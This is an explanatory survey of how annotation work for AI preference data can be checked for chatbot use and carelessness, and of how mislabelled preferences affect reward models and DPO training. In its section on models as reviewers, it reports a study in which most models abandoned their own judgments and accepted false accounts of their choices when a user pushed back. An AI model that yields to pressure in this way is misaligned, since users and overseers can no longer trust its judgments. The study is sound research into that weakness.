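Software in the task page can record how someone produces an answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends logging the time between keystrokes, how long each key is held down, backspaces, mouse movements, window switches, and attempts to copy or paste, even where the page blocks them. Someone composing a reason usually pauses and deletes words, while pasted text appears all at once. The paper describes these traces as hard for AI agents to fake consistently, but notes that newer models already vary their mouse movements.

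Such traces are better evidence of where text came from than of who made the judgment. Pasted text may come from a word processor instead of ChatGPT, and someone reading a chatbot's answer on her phone can type it out with natural pauses and mistakes. A comparison task that doesn't ask for a written reason may produce only a few mouse movements and a click to record.

Researchers commonly block these shortcuts. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 32.3% reported disabling copy and paste, and 19.4% reported adding CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. In experiments with 250 survey respondents, Xu and Malkin found that such measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. One possible reason is that workers who can't paste a chatbot's answer may write hasty ones themselves. Xu and Malkin also found that the share of AI-assisted answers ranged from under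 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. A rule that works on one platform could therefore produce mostly false alarms on another.

Screenshots show more of the context, but only for an instant. If the software takes one at a random moment in every ten minutes, a 30-second visit to a chatbot has a 5% chance of being captured. With 20 such visits, the chance that at least one is captured is 64%. A chatbot on a second device would never appear. A screenshot of a chatbot's website also doesn't show whether the annotator asked it to choose an answer or just to explain a technical term.

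### Can reviewers recognise AI text?

According to an internal document obtained by Cox, OpenAI contractors who check other contractors' work for AI use may not use GPTZero, a commercial AI-text detector, or any similar tool, because the tools are unreliable. Under its instructions, they must judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of relying on one clue. Contractors described signs of AI use such as repetitive wording, heavy use of em dashes and very fast completion.

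The available measurements support this caution about detectors. Veselovsky and colleagues' first classifier scored 99% in testing, but they had trained it on summaries of the same abstracts, an advantage a general-purpose detector wouldn't have. Even their second classifier may have wrongly flagged up to 9% of summaries from workers who had copied nothing.

Even a detector with a small error rate can falsely flag many people when they submit a lot of text. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of human-written reasons, and each of 10,000 honest contractors writes 50 a week. In any given week, about 39% of them, or some 3,900 people, would get at least one false flag. If reviewers acted only on five or more flags in a week, they would wrongly act against just one or two people, provided the errors were random.

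But the detector's errors probably aren't random, because people have consistent writing styles. If a contractor writes formally and likes em dashes, the detector might flag most of her reasons. Together, those flags would make the case against her seem stronger, even though they all repeat the same weak clue. Reviewers need evidence of different kinds, such as a reason that praises a detail found in neither answer and was submitted a few seconds after the item opened.

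It is unclear how often human reviewers are right. One contractor told Cox that when colleagues post an example in a group chat and ask whether it is AI, the answer is usually yes. But people mostly post examples they find suspicious, and there may be nobody in the chat who knows the truth, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. A fair test would mix reasons people wrote under supervision with chatbot reasons, some of them edited, and count how often reviewers misjudged each kind.

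If annotators don't write reasons, reviewers have only the labels. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model's labels would stand out from a group's by replacing one human annotator at a time with the model and measuring how much the group's agreement changed. On MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the change was small enough to count as statistically equivalent to no change (p = 0.004). On PolitiFact, a fact-checking dataset, the test didn't establish equivalence (p = 0.155), but this doesn't prove that the model stood out.

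This test looks at only one feature of the labels. Unusually high agreement, especially on unusual answers, could still reveal that ten annotators used the same chatbot. Methods that score annotators by comparing their answers need to account for such agreement.

### Can a model check the annotators?

A developer might avoid these problems by asking an AI model to review the work. Wu tested whether models are steadier than people when someone misstates their choices. Fifteen models from eight providers each compared 200 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained their choices. Their first reply stayed in the conversation, and the next message took one of three forms:

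| Condition | What the next message did |
|---|---|
| False account | Calmly congratulated the model on preferring the answer it had rejected |
| Pressure | Described its choice correctly, but said the other answer was much better and that it should reconsider |
| Control | Described its choice correctly, without pressure |

Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false account in no more than 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. When a user pressured the models by disagreeing, the median acceptance rate was 91.4% across thirteen models. That median excludes the other two because a coding error had mixed the false account with the pressure message. Most of the models could therefore identify their own choices but accepted the false account when a user disagreed.

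The models could also reject the false account more easily than the human participants could, because the earlier choice and explanation were still in their input. When Wu had the models first give a choice without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted the false account significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models still rejected the false account almost every time. Models were also more likely to accept a false account when their first choice had disagreed with the human label, which Wu treats as a sign of a weak preference.

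A model isn't always wrong to change its judgment under pressure, since many HH-RLHF comparisons are close and it might reasonably treat a user's opinion as new evidence. But a model that changes sides nine times out of ten when the user offers no argument gives little weight to its first judgment. GPT-4o-mini, one of the models tested, also classified the replies. A second model agreed with its classifications 95.8% of the time on the tests of the false account. Most of the models tested were released in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

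Wu did not ask the models to review human annotators, so the results can't show how accurate the models would be at it. The results do suggest that a reviewer model may simply endorse B if it first learns that R-0417 chose B and that her manager agrees. It is safer to hide her label and reason, show the model the two emails in random order, and record its verdict before revealing anything else. The same weakness would make such a model a poor judge of appeals, because it might reverse its decision for anyone who objected, whether or not they had a good case.

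Even with those precautions, disagreement with a model is weak evidence of bad work. The project pays people because it wants to know where their judgment differs from a model's. An annotator who secretly lets a similar chatbot make her choices would probably agree with the model judge more often than her honest colleagues do, so ranking people by that agreement might put her first. A model judge is better suited to picking items for a human to review again, especially those where it can cite a checkable fact, such as a date that appears in only one email.

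### Costs to the people being checked

Monitoring affects honest workers as well as dishonest ones. Screenshots and window records can capture private messages or show that someone was reading a medical website during a break. Huang and colleagues surveyed Mechanical Turk workers, and 79.6% said they would answer a question untruthfully if they felt it violated their privacy. More than half said they would answer falsely about their age, and over 40% said the same about gender. A project that asks annotators for more personal information to verify them may therefore get more false answers to those questions.

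Harsh checks that wrongly reject work can also hurt clients by driving away careful workers. The same survey found that workers resented automatic or unexplained rejections and avoided clients known for them. A good approval record doesn't reliably screen out spam. The researchers admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 97%, but still had to discard 59 of 207 responses (29%) as spam or incomplete.

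Clients often act on uncertain evidence. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed AI-generated answers, 38.6% rejected submissions and the same share blocked workers. Mercor told Cox that it removes people once it confirms AI use, but did not explain what counts as confirmation or whether a contractor can appeal.

The reviewers' document that Cox obtained instructs reviewers not to say why they suspect AI, since people who know the signs can hide them more easily. But someone told only that her work lacks "authenticity" can't point out that she always writes that way, or that she drafted her answer in a word processor. Unexplained penalties can also lead to more false records, as with the Kenyan annotator who started running several accounts after his suspension.

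A company could tell the annotator which items are in dispute without revealing how it detected them, and have someone who hasn't seen the first verdict review her response. It could offer annotators who fail a test of gold questions a second test with 20 new items. In the example where honest raters are 75% accurate, 203 of the 950 honest raters fail the first test, but only about 44 would fail both. The second test would let through about three of the 47 guessers who had failed the first.

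## How can annotators be scored when no right answer is known?

Gold questions cover only items with known answers, and repeated items show only whether an annotator is consistent. For the rest of the log, a developer has to compare several annotators' answers to the same items. One approach estimates how often each annotator is wrong and weights the votes accordingly. Another, peer prediction, pays annotators based on a statistical comparison of their answers, designed so that honest work earns the most.

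### Estimating error rates from the labels alone

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, had medical records in mind, where observers make errors and nobody may know the patient's true condition. Their method alternates between guesses about the items and guesses about the people:

1. Guess the true label of each item, for example by majority vote.
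2. Count how often each annotator departs from those guesses.
3. Use the resulting error rates, and how common each label is, to calculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Recount the errors using those probabilities, and repeat until the estimates settle.

The third step can overrule a majority. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time says email A is better, while two raters who are right 60% of the time say B is. If A is better, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the odds are now 4 to 1 for A. If B is the right answer on nine items out of ten, the odds for A are only 4 to 9, so B is still the better guess.

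Estimating accuracy without the right answers sounds circular, but patterns of agreement contain the information. With two equally common labels, the 90% rater agrees with each of the others on 58% of items, while the two weaker raters agree with each other on only 52%. If the three raters make independent errors, the first rater's accuracy p₁ follows from

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

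where a₁₂ is the share of items on which raters 1 and 2 agree. Here the right-hand side is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, which gives an accuracy of 90%. An accuracy of 10% also solves the equation, so the developer has to assume that raters do better than chance.

Dawid and Skene call their algorithm "slow but sure", and this example shows why. The table follows a simplified version with one error rate per rater and a log large enough for luck to average out:

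| Round | Estimated accuracy of the 90% rater | Estimated accuracy of each 60% rater | Probability of A when only the 90% rater chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 76% | 31% |
| 2 | 78% | 70% | 41% |
| 3 | 77% | 67% | 45% |
| 6 | 77% | 64% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 60% | 80% |

Real logs are smaller. With only 100 shared items, each agreement rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so 52% and 58% could easily come out in the wrong order.

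The full method gives each annotator a table of error rates, called a confusion matrix, with a row for each true label. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with people who sort pictures of galaxies. One worker may do badly on spiral galaxies while another calls every galaxy elliptical, and a single accuracy figure would not show the difference.

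A bigger table takes more labels to fill. Venanzi and colleagues describe a dataset in which 1,960 workers sorted 98,980 tweets, but 30% of the workers judged only 15 tweets each. The Dawid-Skene method may rate a worker as perfect or hopeless from a single label. Bayesian versions start with a cautious assumption, such as that workers do somewhat better than chance, and revise it as labels accumulate.

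Venanzi and colleagues compared methods for combining workers' judgments about whether a database entry matched a name in a news article, using a measure on which random guessing scores 0.50 and perfect ranking scores 1. Majority vote scored 0.38 with US workers and 0.39 with Indian workers. A Bayesian version of Dawid-Skene scored 0.64 and 0.54, and a simpler model with one accuracy figure per worker scored 0.72 and 0.63. On a third dataset, majority vote slightly beat the Bayesian version (0.727 against 0.705 on a different measure). Weighting workers seems to help most when many of them are unreliable, and the extra detail in Dawid-Skene's confusion matrices can make the results worse.

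### When raters make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that, among items with the same true label, raters make errors independently of one another. Raters who misread a guideline in the same way, or consult the same chatbot, violate that assumption.

If the two 60% raters both copy one chatbot that is right 60% of the time, they agree with each other on every item and still agree with the careful rater on 58%. The formula then estimates the copiers' accuracy at 100% and the careful rater's at 58%. A developer who trusted these figures would discard the careful rater's labels, which are the most accurate in the log.

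Partial overlap is also costly. If every pair of raters has errors with correlation ρ, the average of n ratings is about as precise as the average of

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten raters with a correlation of 0.3 carry about as much information as 10 / 3.7, or 2.7, independent raters. A hundred carry as much as 3.3, and no number of extra raters can raise the figure beyond 1/0.3, which is also about 3.3. (The formula describes averages, so the loss for a majority vote will differ somewhat.) A developer in this position gains more from people with different training or backgrounds than from more people of the same kind. Measuring ρ requires some items with known answers, because raters who share an error simply appear to agree.

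### Paying for agreement

Dawid-Skene estimates reliability after the work is done. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, is meant to influence the work itself through pay. In its simplest form, an annotator earns money whenever her answer matches another randomly chosen annotator's.

This version rewards everyone for always answering A. A single annotator can also gain by cheating while everyone else is honest. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only 5% of messages are toxic. If honest raters correctly judge 80% of toxic messages and 80% of non-toxic ones, two of them agree on 68% of messages, but a rater who always clicks "not toxic" agrees with an honest rater on 77%.

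In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues proposed a remedy called correlated agreement. It rewards an annotator for matching a colleague on the same item and deducts the rate at which her answers match the colleague's answers to different items:

score = agreement on the same item − agreement across different items

Someone who always answers A matches just as often on different items, so the deduction cancels her reward.

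| What all the raters do | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Click at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Judge honestly, 80% accurate, labels balanced | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Judge honestly, 80% accurate, 5% of items toxic | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Judge close calls honestly, with people split 60–40 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
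| Copy the same chatbot, labels balanced | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Among the close calls in the table, half the items lean toward A and half toward B. Honest annotators score only 0.02 on them, and each would need roughly 2,500 comparisons for that score to be two standard errors above zero. Peer prediction can work without a true label, but only if something about the items makes honest answers correlate.

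For scales with more than two options, the method counts two answers as agreeing if they appear on the same item more often than expected by chance. On the HelpSteer3 scale, "slightly better" and "much better" might therefore count as a match.

Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no annotator gains by deviating if everyone else is honest. But if all the annotators secretly agreed to swap A and B, they would still earn 0.18. The method also needs many similar shared items, and each annotator should apply the same approach to all of them. Any link between two annotators' answers should come from the items themselves, not from collusion or a common outside source.

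Many versions also assume that participants share the same expectations about how others will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, call this unrealistic because people have different life experiences. They prove that in their own version, a large and diverse pool of participants approximately restores the incentive for honesty if the differences between people's expectations stay within limits.

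### When everyone asks the same chatbot

The last row of the table shows the new difficulty, which is that raters who all copy one model score 0.50 each, or slightly less if the model sometimes answers the same question differently, compared with 0.18 for honest work. A rater who copies alone can also outscore honest colleagues. If her chatbot is 90% accurate and her colleagues are 80% accurate, she agrees with them on 74% of items and scores 0.24. Zhang and colleagues found signs of this problem in real preference data, where GPT-4's labels were initially more informative about a person's labels than one expert's labels were about another's.

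They propose that the developer ask a language model the same questions. The software groups the items by the model's answer and calculates correlated agreement separately within each group. In the group where the model's answer is A, someone who copied the model also answered A every time. She agrees with other copiers as often on different items as on the same item, so her score is zero. Honest raters still score above zero because they sometimes agree for reasons that the model's answer doesn't capture.

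Suppose the developer's model is 90% accurate, honest raters are 80% accurate, and the labels are balanced:

| What the raters do | Same item | Different items in the same group | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.615 | 0.065 |
| Copy the developer's model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| All copy another model that matches the developer's on 80% of items | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

In the last row, the developer checks against the wrong model, and the copiers earn about five times as much as the honest raters. Zhang and colleagues suggest running several likely models, scoring each annotator against each one, and keeping the annotator's lowest score.

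They tested the method's assumptions with five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on two public datasets. In one, five Mechanical Turk workers had judged each of 3,459 social media comments for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. In the other, two ordinary labellers and two experts from Prolific had compared each of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers. Separate runs of a model were still correlated after sorting by that model's answer, so the method can't guarantee honesty against every strategy. But when the developer and the cheaters used the same model, people's answers still had more in common with one another than with the model's. This protects against simple strategies, such as judging some items and copying the chatbot's answers for the rest, but not against more elaborate ways of combining one's own judgment with the chatbot's.

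To test detection, the researchers replaced some of the original labellers with simulated cheaters. Some reported GPT-4's labels, some answered at random, and some gave the most common label 90% of the time and guessed the rest of the time. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen original labeller outscores a randomly chosen cheater, averaged over different mixtures of cheaters. The figures in brackets mark the worst tenth of mixtures.

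| Scoring method | Hatefulness | Offensiveness | Toxicity | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 0.66 (0.45) | 0.80 (0.68) | 0.60 (0.40) | 0.65 (0.40) |
| Correlated agreement | 0.84 (0.75) | 0.92 (0.88) | 0.89 (0.83) | 0.70 (0.43) |
| Dawid-Skene | 0.81 (0.70) | 0.89 (0.82) | 0.85 (0.79) | 0.68 (0.41) |
| Correlated agreement, sorted by GPT-4's answer | 0.85 (0.81) | 0.94 (0.91) | 0.91 (0.87) | 0.85 (0.77) |

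The adjustment matters most for preferences. On preference data, the three older methods did worse than a coin toss in the worst tenth of mixtures, meaning that cheaters tended to outscore real labellers. The older methods can do better when few labellers use AI or when each uses a different model, because isolated cheaters stand out even without the adjustment. In nearly all cases, the developer could run the model on only half the items and still beat ordinary correlated agreement.

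An average of 0.85 is still too low to justify dismissing annotators automatically. In about 15% of comparisons between a real labeller and a cheater, the cheater scores higher, and some of the original labellers scored below the average cheater. Those labellers may have had harder items, or they may have cheated too, since the researchers treated all the original labels as careful work. The simulated AI users also copied every answer, whereas Carol, the worker who told New Scientist how her chatbot use had grown, began by asking only for checks. The method also assumes that human judgment remains the standard. If a model judges better than the annotators do, what the annotators still have in common after the adjustment may be mostly their shared mistakes.

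### Bonuses with a cut-off

So far, honest work scores best only on average, but companies often act on a cut-off. Suppose R-0417 and an honest colleague both label two items under correlated agreement, where the lowest possible score is −1. If both are 80% accurate and the labels are balanced, R-0417 has a 5.1% chance of scoring −1 when she works honestly. She gets that score when she gives the two items different answers and her colleague gives the opposite ones. She can't get it if she answers A both times, so always answering A is safer for her if the company removes anyone who scores −1.

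Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, propose a stricter standard to deal with this. A scoring method is stochastically dominant truthful if, for every cut-off t,

P(honest score ≥ t) ≥ P(score from any other strategy ≥ t)

whenever the colleague is honest. Under such a method, no cut-off makes cheating the better bet, and neither does any other pay rule that rises with the score.

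The existing methods examined don't meet this standard without strong assumptions. One of them, the peer truth serum, pays more for matching a peer on a rare answer. If 10% of answers are "toxic", a match on "toxic" pays 1/0.1, or 10, and a match on "harmless" pays 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Always answering "toxic" lowers the average payment but raises the chance of the biggest one, and only that chance matters if the bonus goes only to top scores.

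Any scoring method that rewards honesty on average and has a bounded range can meet the standard by converting its score into a chance of winning a fixed prize in a random draw. On a scale from −1 to 1, a score of 0.18 would become a 59% chance, and a score of 0 would become a 50% chance. Honesty then always improves the odds, but an annotator who works carefully through a hundred items may still lose the single draw. Splitting the items into 50 pairs and holding a draw for each pair makes the result about seven times more sensitive to effort, relative to the random spread in scores, than a single draw.

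Zhang and colleagues also designed a method that avoids lotteries, called enforced agreement. It works like this for 100 comparisons:

1. The company fixes how many A's and B's will count toward the score, say 50 of each.
2. R-0417 submits 60 A's and 40 B's.
3. For scoring, the software picks ten of her A's at random and changes them to B's.
4. It then counts how often the adjusted answers match her colleague's.

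If both annotators are honest and 80% accurate on balanced items, she can expect to match the other annotator on about 64 items (90 × 0.68 + 10 × 0.32). If she had answered A every time, the software would have changed 50 of her answers at random, and she could expect to match on only 50 items.

The researchers prove that this meets their standard when there are two possible labels and a colleague is more likely to give a label when the annotator saw it too. The proof doesn't extend to most tasks with three or more labels, so it doesn't cover a graded preference scale. The standard also doesn't cover contests in which pay depends on rank.

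The tests were simulations based on two real datasets. In the first, 18 people had judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. With these two-label judgments, enforced agreement responded to effort more than any other method that met the standard, except when the two labels were almost equally common. In the second, 110 people had sorted tweets into four categories, and a lottery version of the peer truth serum did best among the methods that still met the standard.

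The researchers also simulated 50 workers who each labelled 50 items and chose the level of effort that paid them best. A bonus for scoring above a cut-off, combined with enforced agreement, achieved a given level of effort for the lowest total payment. Cut-off bonuses had a larger advantage over pay that rose steadily with the score when the company wanted more effort.

None of this shows that real people would respond the same way. The simulated workers knew exactly how effort affected their pay, while a real annotator would have to trust a score that depends on a stranger's answers and on random changes to her own answers. The study of copied AI labels did not pay anyone based on its scores. Qiu and colleagues write that mechanisms with a proven incentive for honesty have worked in crowdsourcing, but their own experiments involved language models. They scored each answer by how much it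 helped another model predict a third model's answer. Training on these scores restored most of the truthfulness that a model had lost in deliberately harmful training. But training directly changes a model to raise its score, while payment influences an annotator only if she understands it and cares about it.

### What happens to an honest minority

Agreement scores assume that careful people tend to give the same answers. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators share one reading of "offensive", while the other ten grew up with the slang in the messages and read it differently. Everyone is careful and perfectly consistent, and both groups use each label half the time. Under correlated agreement with randomly chosen colleagues, the scores are approximately:

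| Items on which the groups differ | Score of a majority member | Score of a minority member |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 80% | 0.42 | −0.22 |

In the last row, a careful member of the minority earns less than someone who clicks at random without reading the messages, who earns zero. If she can guess what the majority will say, she can raise her score from −0.22 to 0.42 by reporting that instead. The payment scheme would then reward the deliberate misreporting it was meant to prevent. The usual proof that such schemes reward honest reporting doesn't cover her case, because it assumes that annotators are interchangeable and that she knows nothing about the majority's view beyond what she can infer from her own judgment.

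The Dawid-Skene method also misjudges an annotator who understands slang that most of the others don't. If she matches the consensus on only 20% of items, the method estimates that she is 20% accurate and counts her vote for A as 4-to-1 evidence for B. That may be right for someone who has confused two buttons, but here it counts her correct answers as evidence for the wrong ones.

Scoring annotators against similar annotators would help, and some methods infer the groups from the labels. Venanzi and colleagues tested one that pools workers with similar confusion matrices, and it did slightly better than the ordinary Bayesian version on all three datasets. But such a method could also group ten people because they use the same chatbot and therefore give similar answers. Separate estimates for each group or pair of annotators also require more items labeled in common. Such data are usually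 scarce, which is partly why Zhang and colleagues assumed that annotators are interchangeable.

Repeated items provide a useful second measure, because Liu and colleagues' self-consistency check doesn't penalise an annotator for disagreeing with others. If R-0417 contradicts both her colleagues and herself, it is reasonable to suspect that she was careless or had no opinion. If she contradicts only her colleagues, she may have misunderstood the guideline or noticed something they missed. Someone has to read her reasons to find out, and until then her pay shouldn't depend on agreement.

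## How much harm do wrong labels do, and how far can they be repaired?

No check or payment scheme removes every wrong label, so developers need to know how much the remaining ones matter. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers swap some labels in a public preference dataset and train a reward model on the result.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu ran such an experiment on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that also supplied the answers for the choice blindness study. The training set has 160,800 pairs of answers. Wu swapped the winner and loser in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the pairs, chosen at random, and trained two kinds of reward model on each version. One, DeBERTa, has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the other, Gemma-2-2B, has two billion. The 8,552 test pairs kept their original labels.

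Swapping labels reduced the reward margin much faster than accuracy. Accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the model scores the recorded winner higher. The reward margin is the winner's score minus the loser's, averaged over the test pairs. With 10% of labels swapped, DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a routine quality check would probably miss. Wu estimated that DeBERTa's margin halves when 16.3% of labels are swapped, and Gemma's when 32.6% are.

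| Labels swapped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Test pairs on which DeBERTa changed its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy changes so little partly because changes in opposite directions cancel out. With 10% of the labels swapped, DeBERTa's choice went from right to wrong on about 6.1% of test pairs and from wrong to right on about 5.2%. The swaps may not explain every change, since two models trained on the original labels from different random starting points would probably also disagree on some pairs. The correlation between score and answer length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

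To see how this affects the answers a user would get, Wu had another model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. A reward model then picked the answer it scored highest among the first N (best-of-N selection). Wu judged the chosen answers with a reward model trained on the original labels. When the selecting model was trained without swapped labels, selection raised the judge's score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew and was effectively zero at 50%.

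Swapping half the labels at random leaves nothing to learn about which answer won, so the result at 50% is unsurprising and the losses at lower rates are more informative. Wu also found that the corrupted models' own scores for the chosen answers kept rising with N. Random scores would do the same, because the highest of 64 numbers can't be lower than the highest of the first 16, so a developer who watched only those scores wouldn't know that the answers had stopped improving. The judge was also a reward model, so we don't know from this experiment how people would have rated the answers.

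Wu then chose which 30% of the pairs to swap by the size of their margins. Swapping the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping those with the smallest nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa changed its choice on 40% of test pairs when the small-margin pairs were swapped and on 23% when the large-margin pairs were. Wu attributes this to reward models learning disproportionately from small-margin pairs, and expects people to miss swaps most often on these same pairs.

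This test probably exaggerates the harm from ordinary hesitation, because it reversed every label in the chosen group. An annotator who is tired or undecided gets some close calls wrong but rarely all of them. If two answers are equally good, it makes little difference which one the log records as the winner.

### Why other studies find little harm

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped labels in four public datasets and used them to train reward models with up to seven billion parameters. They reported that performance held up until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. At 30%, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of the accuracy they had with the original labels. The worst, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, kept 78.9%.

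These percentages make the models look better than they are, because tossing a coin gives an accuracy of 50%. If a model's normal accuracy were 65%, keeping 78.9% of it would mean an accuracy of about 51%.

Even so, the two studies agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Shen and colleagues also found that as they flipped more labels, the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 0.5, which is another way of describing a shrinking margin. The Bradley-Terry model explains why the margin can shrink while accuracy holds. If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, then

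P(recorded A over B) = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)

where Δ is A's score minus B's. The first term covers choices of A that the log records correctly, and the second covers choices of B that it records as A. If Δ is 2, annotators choose A with probability 0.881. With 10% of labels flipped, the log records A with probability 0.805. A reward model that ignores the flips would infer a gap of about 1.42, because that is the gap that normally produces 0.805.

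| Labels flipped | Recorded chance that A wins | Gap a model infers if it ignores the flips |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.881 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 0.805 | 1.42 |
| 20% | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| 30% | 0.652 | 0.63 |
| 40% | 0.576 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0 |

The gap halves at a flip rate of about 20%, which lies between Wu's two estimates, but A stays ahead until the rate reaches 50%. With unlimited data, random flips below 50% would therefore not reduce accuracy. Real datasets are limited, and flips weaken the evidence on every pair, so when the two options are close, the recorded labels may favor the wrong one by chance.

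A smaller margin isn't necessarily harmful. If every margin shrank in the same proportion, the answers would keep their order and best-of-N selection would pick the same ones. In reinforcement learning, the developer could compensate by weakening the penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point. The changed choices and the lost best-of-N gains are therefore better evidence of harm than the halved margin.

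The effect on a fully trained language model may be larger than the effect on accuracy. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues in which a 10% increase in flipped preference labels could reduce a model's performance by 30%, measured by how often its answers won comparisons. Wu did not run full reinforcement learning, and the reward models that companies use are typically much larger than DeBERTa or Gemma-2-2B. If the difference between those two models reflects a general trend, larger models may tolerate more errors.

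These experiments also start from labels that already contain errors. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of HH-RLHF labels were wrong before any swaps, based on the 63% agreement between the dataset's researchers and annotators. If researchers and annotators make errors independently and equally often, the formula used for repeated answers suggests a higher error rate of about 25%, though some of that would be honest disagreement. Swapping another 16.3% of labels at random would bring the total to about 33%.

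### Training that allows for flips

If a developer knows the flip rate, the simplest remedy is to train the reward model with the formula above. The model then recovers the true gap of 2 from a recorded probability of 0.805, because the formula accounts for the flips that lowered that probability.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, developed a related correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which is high when the model considers the recorded winner unlikely to win. If L(A) is the loss with A recorded as the winner and L(B) is the loss with B recorded instead, robust DPO treats a label for A as

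robust loss = [(1 − ε)L(A) − εL(B)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose A is the true winner and the model's gap is 2, so L(A) is 0.127 and L(B) is 2.127. With ε at 10%, each correct label contributes −0.123 and each flipped label contributes 2.377. Nine correct labels and one flipped label average 0.127, the same as ten correct labels under ordinary DPO.

The correction works only on average, because it can't identify which labels were flipped. It increases every label's influence on the model, including that of the wrong labels, and relies on correct labels outnumbering them. It also needs more data. Under the paper's assumptions, the amount grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², where ε is the flip rate. This factor is about 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

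In one experiment, the researchers trained the language model GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. They used 10,000 preference pairs and flipped each with a probability of 40%. A separate model scored how positive the finished reviews were:

| Training method | Average score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no flips | 0.99 |
| Ordinary DPO | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO, which adds a share of the reversed loss instead of subtracting it | 0.83 |
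| Robust DPO | 0.99 |

The researchers also trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, assuming that 10% of the preference labels were flipped. Robust DPO improved the model's win rate by 51.2% over its starting point, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO.

The film-review test suits robust DPO unusually well because the researchers flipped labels at random, as the formula assumes. With a real log, the developer has to estimate ε. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest trying several values and comparing the results on labels held back from training. But those labels usually contain the same kinds of errors, so the best-scoring value may not be the true one. A recorded probability of 0.805, for example, could come from a gap of 2 with 10% of labels flipped or a gap of 1.42 with none flipped.

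According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. If A wins 75% of the recorded votes, a flip rate of 5% implies that 78% of annotators really preferred A, while a rate of 20% implies 92%. But if a quarter of annotators really did prefer B, correcting for either flip rate would treat some of their votes as errors.

### When the errors aren't random

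Gold questions can help estimate the flip rate, because nearly every vote for the obviously worse answer is an error. But they measure it only on easy pairs, and low effort and fatigue cause more errors on hard ones. Suppose half the pairs in a log are easy and half are hard, with flip rates of 2% and 30%. The average is 16%, and the developer uses that rate for every pair:

| | Easy pair | Hard pair |
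|---|---|---|
| True gap | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| True flip rate | 2% | 30% |
| Recorded share of votes for A | 86.6% | 54.9% |
| Gap inferred without a correction | 1.86 | 0.20 |
| Gap inferred with a 16% flip rate | No upper limit | 0.29 |

If 16% of labels were flipped, even a perfect answer would win only 84% of the recorded votes. The better answer in the easy pair wins 86.6%, which no finite score gap could produce at that flip rate, so training keeps raising that answer's score until something else stops it. On the hard pair, the correction recovers less than a third of the missing gap.

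Errors that annotators share are worse still, because correcting for them with a single flip rate works only if errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose people are evenly split between a long email and a short one, but a fifth of those who prefer the short email vote for the long one because their supervisor has hinted that the client likes long answers. The long email gets 60% of the votes, and one label in ten is false. If the developer corrects for a 10% flip rate, the estimated preference for the long email rises to 62.5%, which is further from the true 50% than the uncorrected figure was.

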